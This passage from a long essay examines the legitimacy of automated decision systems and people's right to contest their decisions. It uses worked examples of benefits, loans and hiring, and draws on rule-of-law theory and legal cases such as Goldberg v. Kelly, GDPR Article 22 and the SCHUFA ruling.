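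The opposite case is an accurate system that allows no appeal. A city's software wrongly fines one owner in a thousand, and the city publishes the rules, the data and the error rate. This meets Lazar's requirement, assuming the city has proper authority to impose fines. On Binns's account, the city's reasons may be acceptable to everyone, but the city isn't accountable to the owners it fines, because they have no way to reject its justification.

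Solum's thesis gives the clearest reason to object on behalf of the one owner in a thousand who never let her home illegally. When the penalty can reach €21,750 and a hearing takes a few hours of an official's time, Solum seems right. The thesis is less obviously right for a system that ranks millions of posts each day, because a hearing for everyone who disliked their ranking would not be feasible, and accuracy with a public explanation might be enough.

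The last case is a well-run system that people still reject. The city publishes its reasons, makes few mistakes and lets an independent tribunal reverse them, but a scandal elsewhere has led residents to distrust all such software. None of the three arguments implies that the system is illegitimate merely because residents dislike it. Binns would ask whether they have an objection that others should accept. But if residents vote to abolish the system, collective self-determination, one of Lazar's values, means that the city could not keep it by pointing to its low error rate.

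Rejection of a system is also evidence about its legitimacy. Abiri regards resistance as a sign that authorisation, reasons or a way to challenge decisions may be missing, and criticises officials who treat it as ignorance that better communication will cure. The city should therefore check carefully whether any of these is missing. If none is, the problem is only one of perceived legitimacy, but it is still serious because people who don't accept a system are less likely to cooperate with it.

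### Acceptance that keeps people quiet

The appeals desk that can't reverse anything illustrates a danger that psychologists have recognised in their own findings. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews three decades of research on procedural justice and sees encouraging implications for cooperation between citizens and governments. But MacCoun warns that if people care about voice, dignity and respect for their own sake, they are also "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation", and raises the possibility of "false consciousness", in which people are content with arrangements that work against their interests.

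The warning is plausible because the effect is strong. Even defendants with long prison sentences are more satisfied when they think that the authorities were honest and the process fair. MacCoun also reports an analysis of civil cases in federal courts in nine American states, where the parties first went to an arbitrator whose award they could accept or reject. Their decision to accept was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

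An organisation that cared only about keeping customers content could send sympathetic letters instead of reviewing its decisions. Suppose a bank has wrongly refused loans to 100 people. Investigating each file would cost $300, and a sympathetic letter would cost $10. If the letters leave customers equally content, the bank saves $29,000, and 100 people still have no loan, including some who would have gone to an ombudsman if the bank had been rude.

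One reply to MacCoun's warning is that people's sense of fairness responds partly to things that do make a process better, such as thoroughness and lack of bias, so their acceptance can be a sign that the process is good. MacCoun's own example from New Jersey supports this. In the 1980s the state began sending car accident claims of up to $15,000 to arbitration, hoping to relieve its courts. But the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because people chose to have a hearing. Both parties rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

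These people got a real hearing and a verdict on the merits, and they could reject the award and go to trial, so they were not obviously victims of manipulation. They would probably have felt the same if someone had explained how the process worked, whereas customers of the powerless appeals desk would not. This suggests that acceptance counts in a system's favour to the extent that people would still accept the system if they had accurate information about what its process can do. Even then, acceptance is evidence that a system is legitimate but does not make it legitimate.

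The test is hard to apply because the bank has the information and a reason not to share it. The frustration effect, in which people resent being invited to speak when what they say can't change the decision, protects them only if they notice that it can't.

### A current defence of the link

Abiri treats legitimacy as recognition, so a system's legitimacy depends on whether the people it governs see its power as rightful. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri argues that law can't manufacture trust but can create conditions in which people are more likely to recognise authority, and proposes three principles for creating them. Institutions that people already regard as authoritative should make the rules for AI (integration). They should publish rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use (familiarity). People should get "a credible second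 look" at decisions that affect them (contestation).

A challenge must be easy to file, and deadlines must be short. The reviewer must be impartial and have guaranteed access to the record, and the company whose decision is under review must not control which cases the reviewer can hear. Remedies must correct wrong outcomes, and a public register should list appeals, results and any changes to the rules. Abiri warns that merely "theatrical" appeals lead the public to see process as a performance.

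These are good rules, but recognition alone doesn't explain why they are needed. If legitimacy is belief, a convincing sham review produces it as effectively as a real one. Abiri answers that legitimacy built on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, because audiences expect more and lose trust when they realise a process is only for show. This prediction about audiences gives no reason to object to a sham that nobody discovers, and the Chinese respondents gave some credit to legal form that lacked much of its usual substance. Legal form had a smaller effect than cues such as voice and respectful treatment, but a company can stage those too.

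Abiri could condemn the undiscovered sham only by adding a claim about what people are owed, like those of Solum, Binns and Lazar. This would change the proposal little, because its requirements for a second look already fit their arguments. A reviewer who can reverse decisions gives people a meaningful part in the process, and the public register gives the community some of the information Lazar wants it to have. The claim that these measures will also win acceptance rests mainly on older research into human authorities, and experiments on automated decisions support it less consistently.

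### A private firm that people can leave

A city can fine an owner without her consent, while a bank that refuses a loan is exercising something closer to the ordinary freedom to choose whom to do business with. Binns notes that we accept some private choices that would be outrageous in a public official. For example, people may choose romantic partners by sex, and nobody objects when dating services match them that way. Binns says governments may rightly face stricter standards than companies, although companies often still have to justify themselves on grounds that the public can accept.

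A firm might argue that customers who stay have consented, because they could leave, and that their consent entitles it to decide as it likes. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a small lender in a competitive market. Solum's argument is much weaker there, because the lender's decision doesn't bind anyone finally. Lazar's is too, because such a lender hardly governs anyone. But the objection to refusing people for reasons that nobody should have to accept, such as their race, still applies.

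But "consent" describes Ruth's situation poorly, because she is an applicant the bank turned away, not a customer who chose to stay. People who do stay may also have doubts, like the job seekers who questioned employers' right to use AI in hiring but would apply anyway. And when many organisations use the same software, switching from one to another doesn't free a person from its maker's influence.

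Leaving works least well with the largest platforms. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Procedures like this can make moderation less arbitrary. In Abiri's view, they can justify how a platform uses its power over public debate, but not the fact that it has that power. Abiri cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who similarly argues that fair procedures don't give companies the consent of the governed.

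Someone who closes her account still lives in a society whose public debate the platform helps to shape. Lazar argues that a decision to promote or demote one person's post may matter little, but millions of such decisions together can affect how well a democracy works. Neither leaving nor winning an appeal gives her a say in that combined effect. Abiri proposes that public bodies, or regulators supervising an industry code, make the rules for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunity or legal outcomes, with lighter publication duties for other systems.

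## Arbitrariness and what the rule of law asks

A right to challenge decisions might do good even if it persuades nobody that a system is legitimate. Its defenders also claim that it exposes arbitrary decisions and so serves the rule of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the basic requirement of the rule of law is that people in authority use their power within a framework of established public norms, not simply as they prefer.

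"Arbitrary" is a harder term, because people apply it to several different faults. Suppose a city pays a heating allowance to anyone whose income over the past year averaged less than $1,500 a month. Elena earns $1,300 every four weeks. Her 13 payments a year total $16,900, or about $1,408 a month, so she qualifies. But the city's software counts only what she received in the month before she applied. One month each year includes two of her payments, and she applied just after that month. The software recorded an income of $2,600 and refused her. Her neighbour Tom, who earns the same $16,900 in twelve equal payments, got the allowance.

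### What a consistent system can still get wrong

A decision can be arbitrary because no sensible reason supports it. Software is prone to this fault when it learns accidental patterns in its training data. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) describes a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE". The scanner in the ambulance stamped that word on its images, and patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance. The program could give the same answer for the same image every time and still be arbitrary, because its answers depended on the stamp rather than the patient's lungs.

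A decision can also be arbitrary because it breaks the decision-maker's own rules, as Elena's refusal does. The published rule uses average income over a year, but the code checks a single month. Running the code again would produce the same refusal. Smuha (2024) argues in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* that consistent execution does not make a system's results foreseeable, and mentions a flaw in a Swedish system that wrongly stopped benefits for about 70,000 unemployed people.

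Code can depart from a rule even when the programmer makes no mistake. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify the application. Smuha explains that legislators chose broad words so that officials could allow for events nobody had foreseen. A programmer would have to replace those words with a list of circumstances. Software that applied the list perfectly would still turn away some people the legislators wanted to include.

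Elena could also complain that the city treated her and Tom differently although their cases are alike. Software produces the same output from the same input, but this guarantees equal treatment only to people with identical data, and Elena's data differ from Tom's in a way that shouldn't matter. Creel and Hellman, following the legal scholar Peter Westen, point out that people are alike or unlike only with respect to some purpose. Elena and Tom are alike if the purpose is to help poor households with their heating, but unlike if it is to study how employers pay wages. Anyone who complains of unequal treatment therefore needs to know what the rule is for.

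Finally, power itself can be arbitrary, whatever decisions its holder makes. In 1997 the philosopher Philip Pettit gave the name "freedom as non-domination" to the idea that people are free to the extent that nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates the idea with a slave who learns over many years to predict his master's moods and so is punished less and less. He is better off but no freer, because the master can still do as he likes. Elena might likewise work out how the software behaves and time her applications to suit it. The city would still have arbitrary power over her if nothing made it answer for its decisions.

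Discretion alone doesn't make power arbitrary in this sense. The United States Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion but holds it to publicly known goals. Philosophers disagree about what kind of control keeps power from being arbitrary. On a procedural view, rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned must reliably constrain the power. On a democratic view, the people under the power must control it, directly or indirectly. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If Bob refuses to return it tonight, he is following her instructions.

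An appeal to an independent tribunal meets most of the demands of the procedural view, but fewer of those of the democratic view. Elena could get the tribunal to enforce the $1,500 limit, but the appeal would give her no say in setting it. She can at least vote in city elections, while Ruth has no comparable influence over her bank's 90% threshold.

Perfect consistency protects people only from getting different answers on the same data, for instance because an official is tired or dislikes them. That protection is worth having, but as Smuha observes, automation moves discretion to the people who write the code, and these are often a private contractor's employees. A programmer's decision to check one month's income affects every applicant in the city, while an official's whim affects only the people who come to her desk.

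### Public rules, guidance and a hearing

In the 1960s the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight principles that later writers treat as basic requirements of the rule of law. Rules should be general, public, intelligible, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply only to the future, and officials should follow them. Elena's city violates the last principle, which Fuller called congruence. If it keeps its code secret, it also violates the requirement that rules be public, because the rule people can read is not the one it applies.

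Fuller valued these principles for two main reasons. Judging people by secret or retroactive rules shows indifference to their ability to direct their own lives. He also believed that officials who have to justify their decisions will generally make better ones, and that even cruel regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. Critics reply that American slave law and South African apartheid law show that a state can draft and administer its rules carefully and still be hideously unjust. This is a serious objection to any claim that openness leads to justice, but it does not apply to the narrower claim that openness makes it easier to see when officials depart from their own rules.

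Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, made a more modest case. Law must be able to guide people's conduct, and people can plan only around rules they can find out about and rely on. Raz compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife cut better whether someone uses it for good or ill. He included fair hearings and accessible courts among its requirements, but largely because people can rely on published law only if judges apply it correctly.

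On this view, Elena should be able to challenge the refusal because she planned her winter budget around the published limit, and a successful challenge makes the city keep to that limit. But as with Ruth's plans, reliable auditors would serve this purpose just as well as a hearing.

Waldron (2011), in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure*, gives a reason why she should have one anyway. Legal philosophers have concentrated on the form of rules, but people who call for the rule of law usually want courts and proper procedures. Waldron therefore adds a procedural list to Fuller's. Before a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on someone, an impartial tribunal should hear the case. The person should be able to present evidence, argue about what the rules mean, and hear reasons that respond to those arguments, and should have some right of appeal. Lawyers for the detainees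 at Guantanamo Bay asked for protections of this kind.

Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because a person has her own view of her situation and can explain it. An inspector can condemn a house on measurements alone, and software that scores Elena from payroll data treats her in much the same way, even when the score is right. Like Solum's argument about courts, this reason for a hearing concerns what people are owed, so it doesn't depend on how often the software errs.

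Software can also make it impossible to record what a person says. Smuha describes a Polish system for profiling unemployed people whose list of reasons for difficulty taking up work did not include homelessness. One official told researchers that for a homeless person she might enter "too much competition" or health restrictions instead, which would put a reason in the file that wasn't the applicant's.

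Waldron acknowledges that if people can argue at a hearing about what a rule means, nobody can be quite sure in advance what it requires. Suppose Elena persuaded a tribunal that "income" should exclude overtime pay. Other applicants would benefit, but the city's budget and everyone's expectations would depend on an interpretation that the next case might change. Waldron considers this tension between argument and predictability largely unavoidable. Software increases the tension, because programmers must settle the meaning of "income" before the program can run, and someone must rewrite the code each time an argument about meaning succeeds.

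Fuller doubted that court-like procedures suited every task of government, and thought them a poor way to manage an economy or allocate its resources. His doubts are a good reason not to hold a trial over every heating allowance, but a weaker reason for refusing to answer a specific objection that Elena can prove with a year's payslips.

Waldron's list covers losses that governments impose, so it applies more directly to Elena than to Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a growing body of work that extends the rule of law to private power, with employment as a main example. This extension requires a further argument for why a bank or employer should meet standards designed for the state.

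### How a challenge brings arbitrariness to light

Fuller's remark about officials who have to explain themselves contains the core of an argument for contestability:

1. A challenge forces the decision-maker to state a reason.
2. Someone can then compare this reason with the published rule and with the decisions in similar cases.
3. If the decision fails either comparison, its arbitrariness is exposed.

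The argument works well in Elena's case. She objects, and the city replies that her monthly income was $2,600. She points out that the rule refers to an average over the year, which was $1,408 according to her payslips. Tom's allowance confirms that the city pays people with the same earnings. Her objection shows that a seemingly routine calculation broke the city's rule and treated like cases differently.

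The first step needs a decision-maker who has a duty to reply and knows the true reason. Smuha reports that the Polish ministry deliberately did not tell the officials who used its profiling system how it worked, so they could not have explained its results. Some machine-learning systems create the same difficulty without any secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice has warned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program singled someone out. A vague or invented reason does not solve the problem. If the city had replied only that Elena's income was "too high", she would have had little to compare with the rule.

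A decision can be checked against a rule only if the rule is specific. If the allowance were for "households in need", the city could defend almost any refusal, and $2,600 in one month would seem a reasonable ground. Comparing cases is harder still, because it requires access to other people's files. Elena knows what Tom earns only because they are neighbours. The city holds thousands of files, and privacy law may rightly prevent it from showing them to her. A single challenger can therefore prove much more easily that a decision broke a rule than that she was treated unequally, unless the reviewer can look at other cases for her.

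Exposing a fault also requires that someone with some power to act on it sees it. The city could pay Elena, apologise and leave the code as it was. If 6,000 eligible people on her wage applied at an even rate over the year, about 500 of them would apply just after their month with two payments and be wrongly refused for the same reason. The city would have corrected one decision without exposing the fault, unless someone had to record why it reversed the decision and look for others like it.

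Some arbitrary rules pass even when every step works. Suppose the city published a rule that it would refuse anyone born on a Tuesday, and then refused every such person. It could state its reason, the reason would match the rule, and it would treat all Tuesday-born applicants alike, but the rule would still be absurd. To condemn it, a reviewer needs a substantive standard, meaning a rule about what a decision may or must rest on. The stated purpose of the allowance might supply one here, since the day people were born has no bearing on whether they need help with heating. The exposure argument therefore supports clear substantive standards as well as clear procedures, although laws differ in how much of either they provide.

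### Does an arbitrary decision wrong anyone?

The argument assumes that an arbitrary decision is worth exposing. Creel and Hellman doubt this for decisions such as hiring and lending, where the law sets no specific criteria for whom to choose. They argue that even when such a decision is arbitrary, the arbitrariness alone does not wrong the person refused.

They ask what an applicant like Ruth could mean by the complaint. If she means that the decision was unpredictable, she has a claim only if the bank gave her some reason to rely on particular criteria. If she means that no rule governed the decision, she is mistaken, since software follows rules. She might instead mean that the decision was unreasonable. But if she thinks the bank should have acted for the good of society, or for her own good, her complaint is that it failed in that duty, and she must first show that the duty exists.

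Ruth's remaining complaint is that the software serves the bank's own aims badly. One mistake isn't enough to prove this, because even the best available software will make some. She would have to show that the evidence favoured a better method across all the bank's applicants. Even then, Creel and Hellman find the complaint odd, because she would be claiming that the bank owed her a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently, which nobody owes to strangers.

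Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. A bank that announces its criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants by breaking a promise or by inviting them to waste their time. An employer who rejects people because of their race wrongs them, even if the reasons are commercially rational. A demand for rational decisions can help uncover such discrimination, because an employer with no sensible reason may be hiding a forbidden one. Creel and Hellman also accept that explanations help people correct inaccurate data.

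This argument has less force against Elena's complaint. A city that pays an allowance under a published rule has no aims in doing so beyond those the rule gives it. Elena qualifies, so the refusal denies her something she is entitled to. Ruth is not entitled to a loan, but the bank recorded a debt she does not owe, and she can object to that false record whether or not the bank's software is good for its profits.

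Pettit's idea of uncontrolled power also still applies. Creel and Hellman ask whether a decision-maker had good enough reasons, while Pettit asks whether it has to answer for them. A lender with excellent reasons could still hold arbitrary power over people who depend on it. The dependence matters because one employer among hundreds who hires only people in purple shoelaces, to borrow Creel and Hellman's example, has little power over anyone. That changes if every employer in town adopts the same rule.

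### Ten employers and one system

Creel and Hellman argue that the real harm arises when many organisations rely on the same system, or on systems that behave alike, because the same people then lose out again and again. In 2021 more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same automated screening product, HireVue. Buying from different suppliers might not solve the problem, because systems that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and data are often scarce. Deep-learning tools for medicine, for example, have been trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York.

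Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects her with probability 0.3. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. If all ten use one system that gives every employer the same answer, the chance is 0.3, or 3 in 10. The table includes two cases in between.

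| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject a qualified applicant | Number shut out per million qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 0.3¹⁰ | about 6 |
| Five share a system, five are independent | 0.3⁶ | 729 |
| Nine share a system, one is independent | 0.3² | 90,000 |
| All ten share a system | 0.3 | 300,000 |

Each employer still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, and these applicants still receive three wrongful rejections on average. The shared system even benefits most of them, since 70% are never wrongly rejected, compared with about 3% when the employers decide independently. The case against it depends on the view that losing every opportunity is much more than ten times as bad as losing one. That seems right for jobs, because a person needs only one, but it would be less convincing for ten restaurants that use the same booking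 software.

Real employers fall between the extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so their errors were never fully independent, and the figure of 6 in a million understates how many people were shut out before automation. The table also shows that even one employer judging for itself reduces the number shut out from 300,000 to 90,000.

Creel and Hellman argue that excluding people on this scale requires a justification. An arbitrary system has none, and a rational one may not have enough, since the employer's convenience is a weak reason to exclude someone from a whole sector. They therefore want to make the systems less uniform instead of looking for arbitrary features. In one of their proposals, which relies on predictive multiplicity, each employer's system would hold a set of equally good models and pick one at random for each decision. If half the models in each set rejected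 Alice, a qualified applicant, the chance that ten employers would all reject her would be 1 in 1,024.

The proposal is in tension with the rule of law because two identical applicants to the same employer could get different answers from a random draw, and neither could predict the result. Creel and Hellman reply that a model would still have chosen each successful candidate for a reason. A lottery seems a fair way to choose among people with an equal claim to a scarce job. The proposal would be much harder to defend for Elena's allowance, because everyone who qualifies should get it.

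### Whether one appeal could reveal the pattern

Suppose Alice applies to ten employers that share a system, and all ten reject her. If she knew she was qualified, this would be strong evidence that their decisions were connected, since the result is about 50,000 times as likely with one shared system as with ten independent ones. But an unqualified applicant would also get ten rejections, whether or not the employers shared a system. So Alice may conclude that she isn't good enough, as Smith and his classmates did at Brinkmann's prejudiced college. She may not know which software any of the employers use.

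An appeal to one employer wouldn't tell Alice whether her ten rejections came from a shared system. The employer can check her file and its own decision for a mistake, but it can't see the nine other rejections. Its error rate is 30% whether or not it shares a system, so even a thorough audit of that employer alone would reveal nothing unusual. Creel and Hellman add that some bias audits ignore very small groups, and Alice may be the only member of hers.

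Alice's appeal might still help her more than it informs anyone else. A reviewer who judges her application afresh restores some of the independence that the shared system removed. Suppose each reviewer reverses half of the wrongful rejections, independently of the others. If qualified applicants appealed against all ten rejections, the share rejected everywhere would fall from 30% to about 0.03%. If they appealed against only two, it would fall to 7.5%. But ten appeals at ten hours each would take Alice 100 hours, and they would achieve nothing if the reviewers ran the same software again.

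How easily a mistake can be corrected also depends on where it lies. If ten banks refuse Ruth because of the same false entry in her credit file, one correction at the source can fix all ten decisions. But if ten employers reject Alice because of a flaw in a shared model, no single employer can repair it, and the supplier that could has no direct dealings with her.

Someone with access to several employers' decisions could find the pattern quite easily. If the same qualified applicants applied to two employers whose independent systems each wrongly rejected 30% of them, only 30% of those rejected by one employer would also be rejected by the other. If the employers shared a system, both would reject the same people. A regulator comparing their lists of rejected applicants could see that the lists matched, but not whether the applicants deserved rejection. Alice's successful appeal would show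 that she did not, and the regulator could then ask the other nine employers why they had rejected her.

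## Clear procedure and clear substantive standards in the right to contest

When the regulator asks the other nine employers why they rejected Alice, the law must have a procedure that requires them to answer. It also needs substantive standards that prohibit certain reasons for rejecting her, because otherwise any answer would be acceptable. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies rights to challenge automated decisions by how they handle procedure and substantive standards.

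The American law professors Kaminski and Urban argued against the direction of US policy. Most US proposals at the time relied on measures that examine a whole system, such as audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban support these measures but argue that individuals also need a right to contest decisions. They model it on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures before it takes something important from a person. Hirsbrunner and colleagues draw on Kaminski and Urban's article and describe the right as both a procedural safeguard and a way to uphold fairness, justice and consistency.

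*Contestability and Law*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, recounts the case of John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City stopped without a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour on due process grounds. Before stopping payments, the city had to give notice and reasons, let the recipient answer the evidence, and have an impartial person decide the case based on what was presented at the hearing.

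The Court became more economical in 1976. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* it told judges to weigh a person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government. A crude version of the test is that a safeguard is worth adding if

d × L > C

where d is the fall in the chance of a wrongful loss, L is the size of that loss and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose that a hearing costs $200 and cuts the chance of a wrongful refusal by 5 percentage points. It is worth holding only if the loss exceeds $4,000. If Elena's heating allowance is worth $600 a winter, she gets no hearing. A written appeal that costs $20 and works equally well passes the test for any loss above $400. This is the error-correction account in legal form, and Solum and Waldron would object that it leaves out what Elena is owed as a person. But it does help to explain why a cheap,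 fixed procedure can be better for people with small claims than an elaborate one.

The constitutional guarantee binds only governments, so Ruth can't invoke it against her bank. Kaminski and Urban would extend a version of it to private decision-makers. The design of the right then becomes important, because a bank would have to run the procedure itself, at a scale no court could handle.

### Four ways to write the right

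Some laws spell out the procedure for contesting a decision in advance, including what notice people get, how long they have to complain and how quickly they must receive an answer. Others say only that people may contest a decision and leave the details to whoever later applies the law. Kaminski and Urban call the first a contestation rule and the second a contestation standard. "Open-ended right" is a clearer name for the second here, because "contestation standard" could be confused with a substantive standard.

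They also distinguish laws that set up only a process from laws that tie the process to specific substantive rights, so that a reviewer knows what makes a decision wrong. The four laws they study fit the resulting table as follows.

| | Process only | Process tied to substantive grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US) | Fair Credit Billing Act (US) |
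| **Details left open** | GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | "Right to be forgotten" (EU) |

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that wants protection from copyright claims removes a video when someone says they own the rights. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then restore the video within 10 to 14 working days unless the claimant goes to court. The law fixes each step, but the platform never has to decide whether the video infringes copyright.

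The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 covers mistakes on credit card bills. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company, which must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. The company can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The Act also lists what counts as an error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived or a payment that the company failed to credit. If Ruth had been disputing a payment missing from a card bill, she would have known her deadline, the company's deadline and the ground on which she should win.

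The right to be forgotten comes from a 2014 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. People can ask a search engine to stop showing certain results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and the search engine has to weigh the request against the public's interest in finding the information. The Court set these grounds but left search engines to work out how to receive and judge requests. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves open both how people can contest a decision and what would make one wrong.

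Neither fixing a procedure's details in advance nor leaving them open is always better. A deadline is easy to set in advance and burdensome to argue about later, so there is little to gain from leaving it open. For other details, the better choice depends on the setting. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, warns that no single design will suit every kind of decision.

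The grounds for a challenge are harder to fix in advance. Some submitters in the Australian consultation that Lyons and colleagues analysed wanted people to be able to challenge a system's training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups, as well as the result in their own case. Several also noted that individuals would struggle to prove such claims. A short list of grounds that an ordinary person can prove, plus a general clause for unforeseen cases, would probably help more applicants than either alone.

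### What each part of a procedure catches

Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, examines a fictional case, based on a real Dutch one, that researchers put to lawyers in several countries. Mrs Ratatouille, whose restaurant lost money in the pandemic, applies for a government bonus on an online platform. On the last page, she learns that she isn't eligible. She cannot correct her application or submit another. When she asks the office, it tells her that the page was a formal denial, though nobody has heard her or given a reason.

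The lawyers had to consider whether that page was a decision. Without proper notice, a refusal can look like a technical message, which people don't appeal against. With notice, people can catch decisions based on false or mistyped facts, which often only the applicant can recognise. If Mrs Ratatouille had typed a wrong figure, one line showing the figure the platform had used would have been enough to reveal the mistake. The notice also has to be readable. According to *Challenging the Machine*, a report on American government systems, the Supreme Court requires notice that people can understand.

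**Time limits** bind both sides, but the decision-maker's matters most. An authority that never answers an objection holds the kind of uncontrolled power that worries Pettit, even if each of its decisions was sensible. Delay also does harm. If the city corrects its refusal of Elena's application in June, she has already gone through the winter without the allowance. The Fair Credit Billing Act puts the burden of delay on the card company, which has to wait for its money while it investigates. *Goldberg* similarly required the city to keep paying existing welfare recipients until the hearing. New applicants like Elena have no payments to protect, so they depend more on a short deadline.

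A reviewer with the record and the power to change the result catches decisions that break the decision-maker's own rules. Someone has to compare Elena's payslips, the published rule and the calculation to see that the software checked only one month. A clerk who can see only the word "ineligible" on a screen will confirm the decision. Unequal treatment is harder to find because the reviewer also needs other people's files.

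A **reasoned answer** exposes decisions made without a good reason, because the decision-maker has to commit to a reason that others can check. If the city told Elena in January that her income was too high and in March that a document was missing, the change would suggest that it had refused first and looked for a reason afterwards.

**Escalation** to someone outside the organisation catches mistakes that the organisation doesn't regard as mistakes. If the city's lawyers believe that "income" means last month's income, even a careful and fair-minded internal reviewer will confirm Elena's refusal. Only an outsider who isn't bound by the lawyers' reading can correct the mistake. Abiri proposes a separate internal appeal unit for private firms, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it.

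A city that refused everyone born on a Tuesday would pass all of these checks, because none of them tests the rule itself.

### When half of the right is missing

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shows what can happen when there is a procedure but no one has to judge the merits. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that copyright owners widely use software to find alleged infringements, which produces large numbers of automated notices with doubtful error rates. When two parties claim the same work, the Act also favors the one who sends a notice. Suppose a former bandmate has a singer's video removed a week before her concert. She sends a counter-notice at once, and the platform restores the video two weeks later, as the law requires. By then the concert has passed, and nobody has decided who owns the song.

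Ruth could meet the same problem at a bank that treats her courteously. It notifies her, replies within a month, and sends her receipt to a manager who could approve the loan, then writes that it has considered the receipt and still prefers not to lend. To get further, she needs a law that makes the refusal unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues would remind the bank of its own 90% threshold. That is a good argument in a negotiation, but a bank that is free to lend to whomever it likes can ignore it.

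Better explanations don't fill this gap. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues that explaining how an algorithm reached a result doesn't reveal whether the result complied with the relevant rules, so policies should state openly which rules govern each use. Even a complete account of how the software turned two payments into $2,600 wouldn't let Elena prove an error if the published rule didn't include the words "averaged over the past year".

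*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) analyses 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and describes two gates that challengers must pass. The procedural gate is access to the evidence, and the doctrinal gate is a rule of law that makes the decision-maker liable. In Stewart's example, a person told that her risk score was 0.73 understands the decision but can't verify the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Cases that lawyers took up are not a fair sample of all wrong decisions, so the study can't show how often people fail at each gate. Its findings do fit the idea that making one gate easier to pass has limited value if challengers still can't pass the other.

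Wronged people need both evidence and a legal claim to win. Suppose 20% of them can get the evidence and 10% of those have a claim, so that 2% can win. Tripling access to evidence would raise this only to 6%. If lawmakers also widened the legal grounds so that 50% had a claim, 30% could win.

The opposite failure occurs when a standard is good but people have no practical way to invoke it. China's data protection law of 2021 gives people transparency rights against public authorities and lets them reject decisions made solely by automated means. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a 2026 comparison of national laws, Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information through a court about an algorithm that a public authority used, and she concludes that the rights exist only in theory.

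Some countries have tried to avoid the problem by limiting what they automate. Since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where officials have no discretion, and the Spanish regions of Catalonia and Andalusia have similar rules. Conticelli's other fictional applicant, Ms Tramp, wants a licence for a newspaper kiosk. That decision depends on the needs of the neighbourhood, so under these rules officials could use software to help assess her application but would have to decide it themselves. With such limits, a fully automated decision always rests on a definite rule that a challenger can cite.

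Elena's refusal shows why that isn't enough. Her city had a definite rule, but the code didn't follow it, so someone has to be able to read the code. France has treated the source code of government algorithms as an administrative document since 2016, and French courts don't let authorities plead trade secrets when individual rights are at stake. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who is eligible for a welfare subsidy. An expert with the code and the published rule could find a mistake like the one in Elena's case without knowing any of the applicants.

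### Article 22 and the score that counts as a decision

Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It normally has a month to respond. A law that authorises the automation must provide its own safeguards, so if Elena lived in the EU, her right to contest might depend on her country's legislation.

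*The right to contest automated decisions* (Bayamlıoglu, 2021) interprets the right as a due process provision that requires organisations to be transparent enough for people to use it. That is a sensible reading, but Article 22 contains no grounds on which a challenge should succeed. A challenger has to find them elsewhere, such as in discrimination law or in the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which would help Ruth.

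The word "solely" caused another difficulty, which reached the Court of Justice in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. She asked the agency to explain its assessment and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

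In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would be answerable, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have refused anyone credit.

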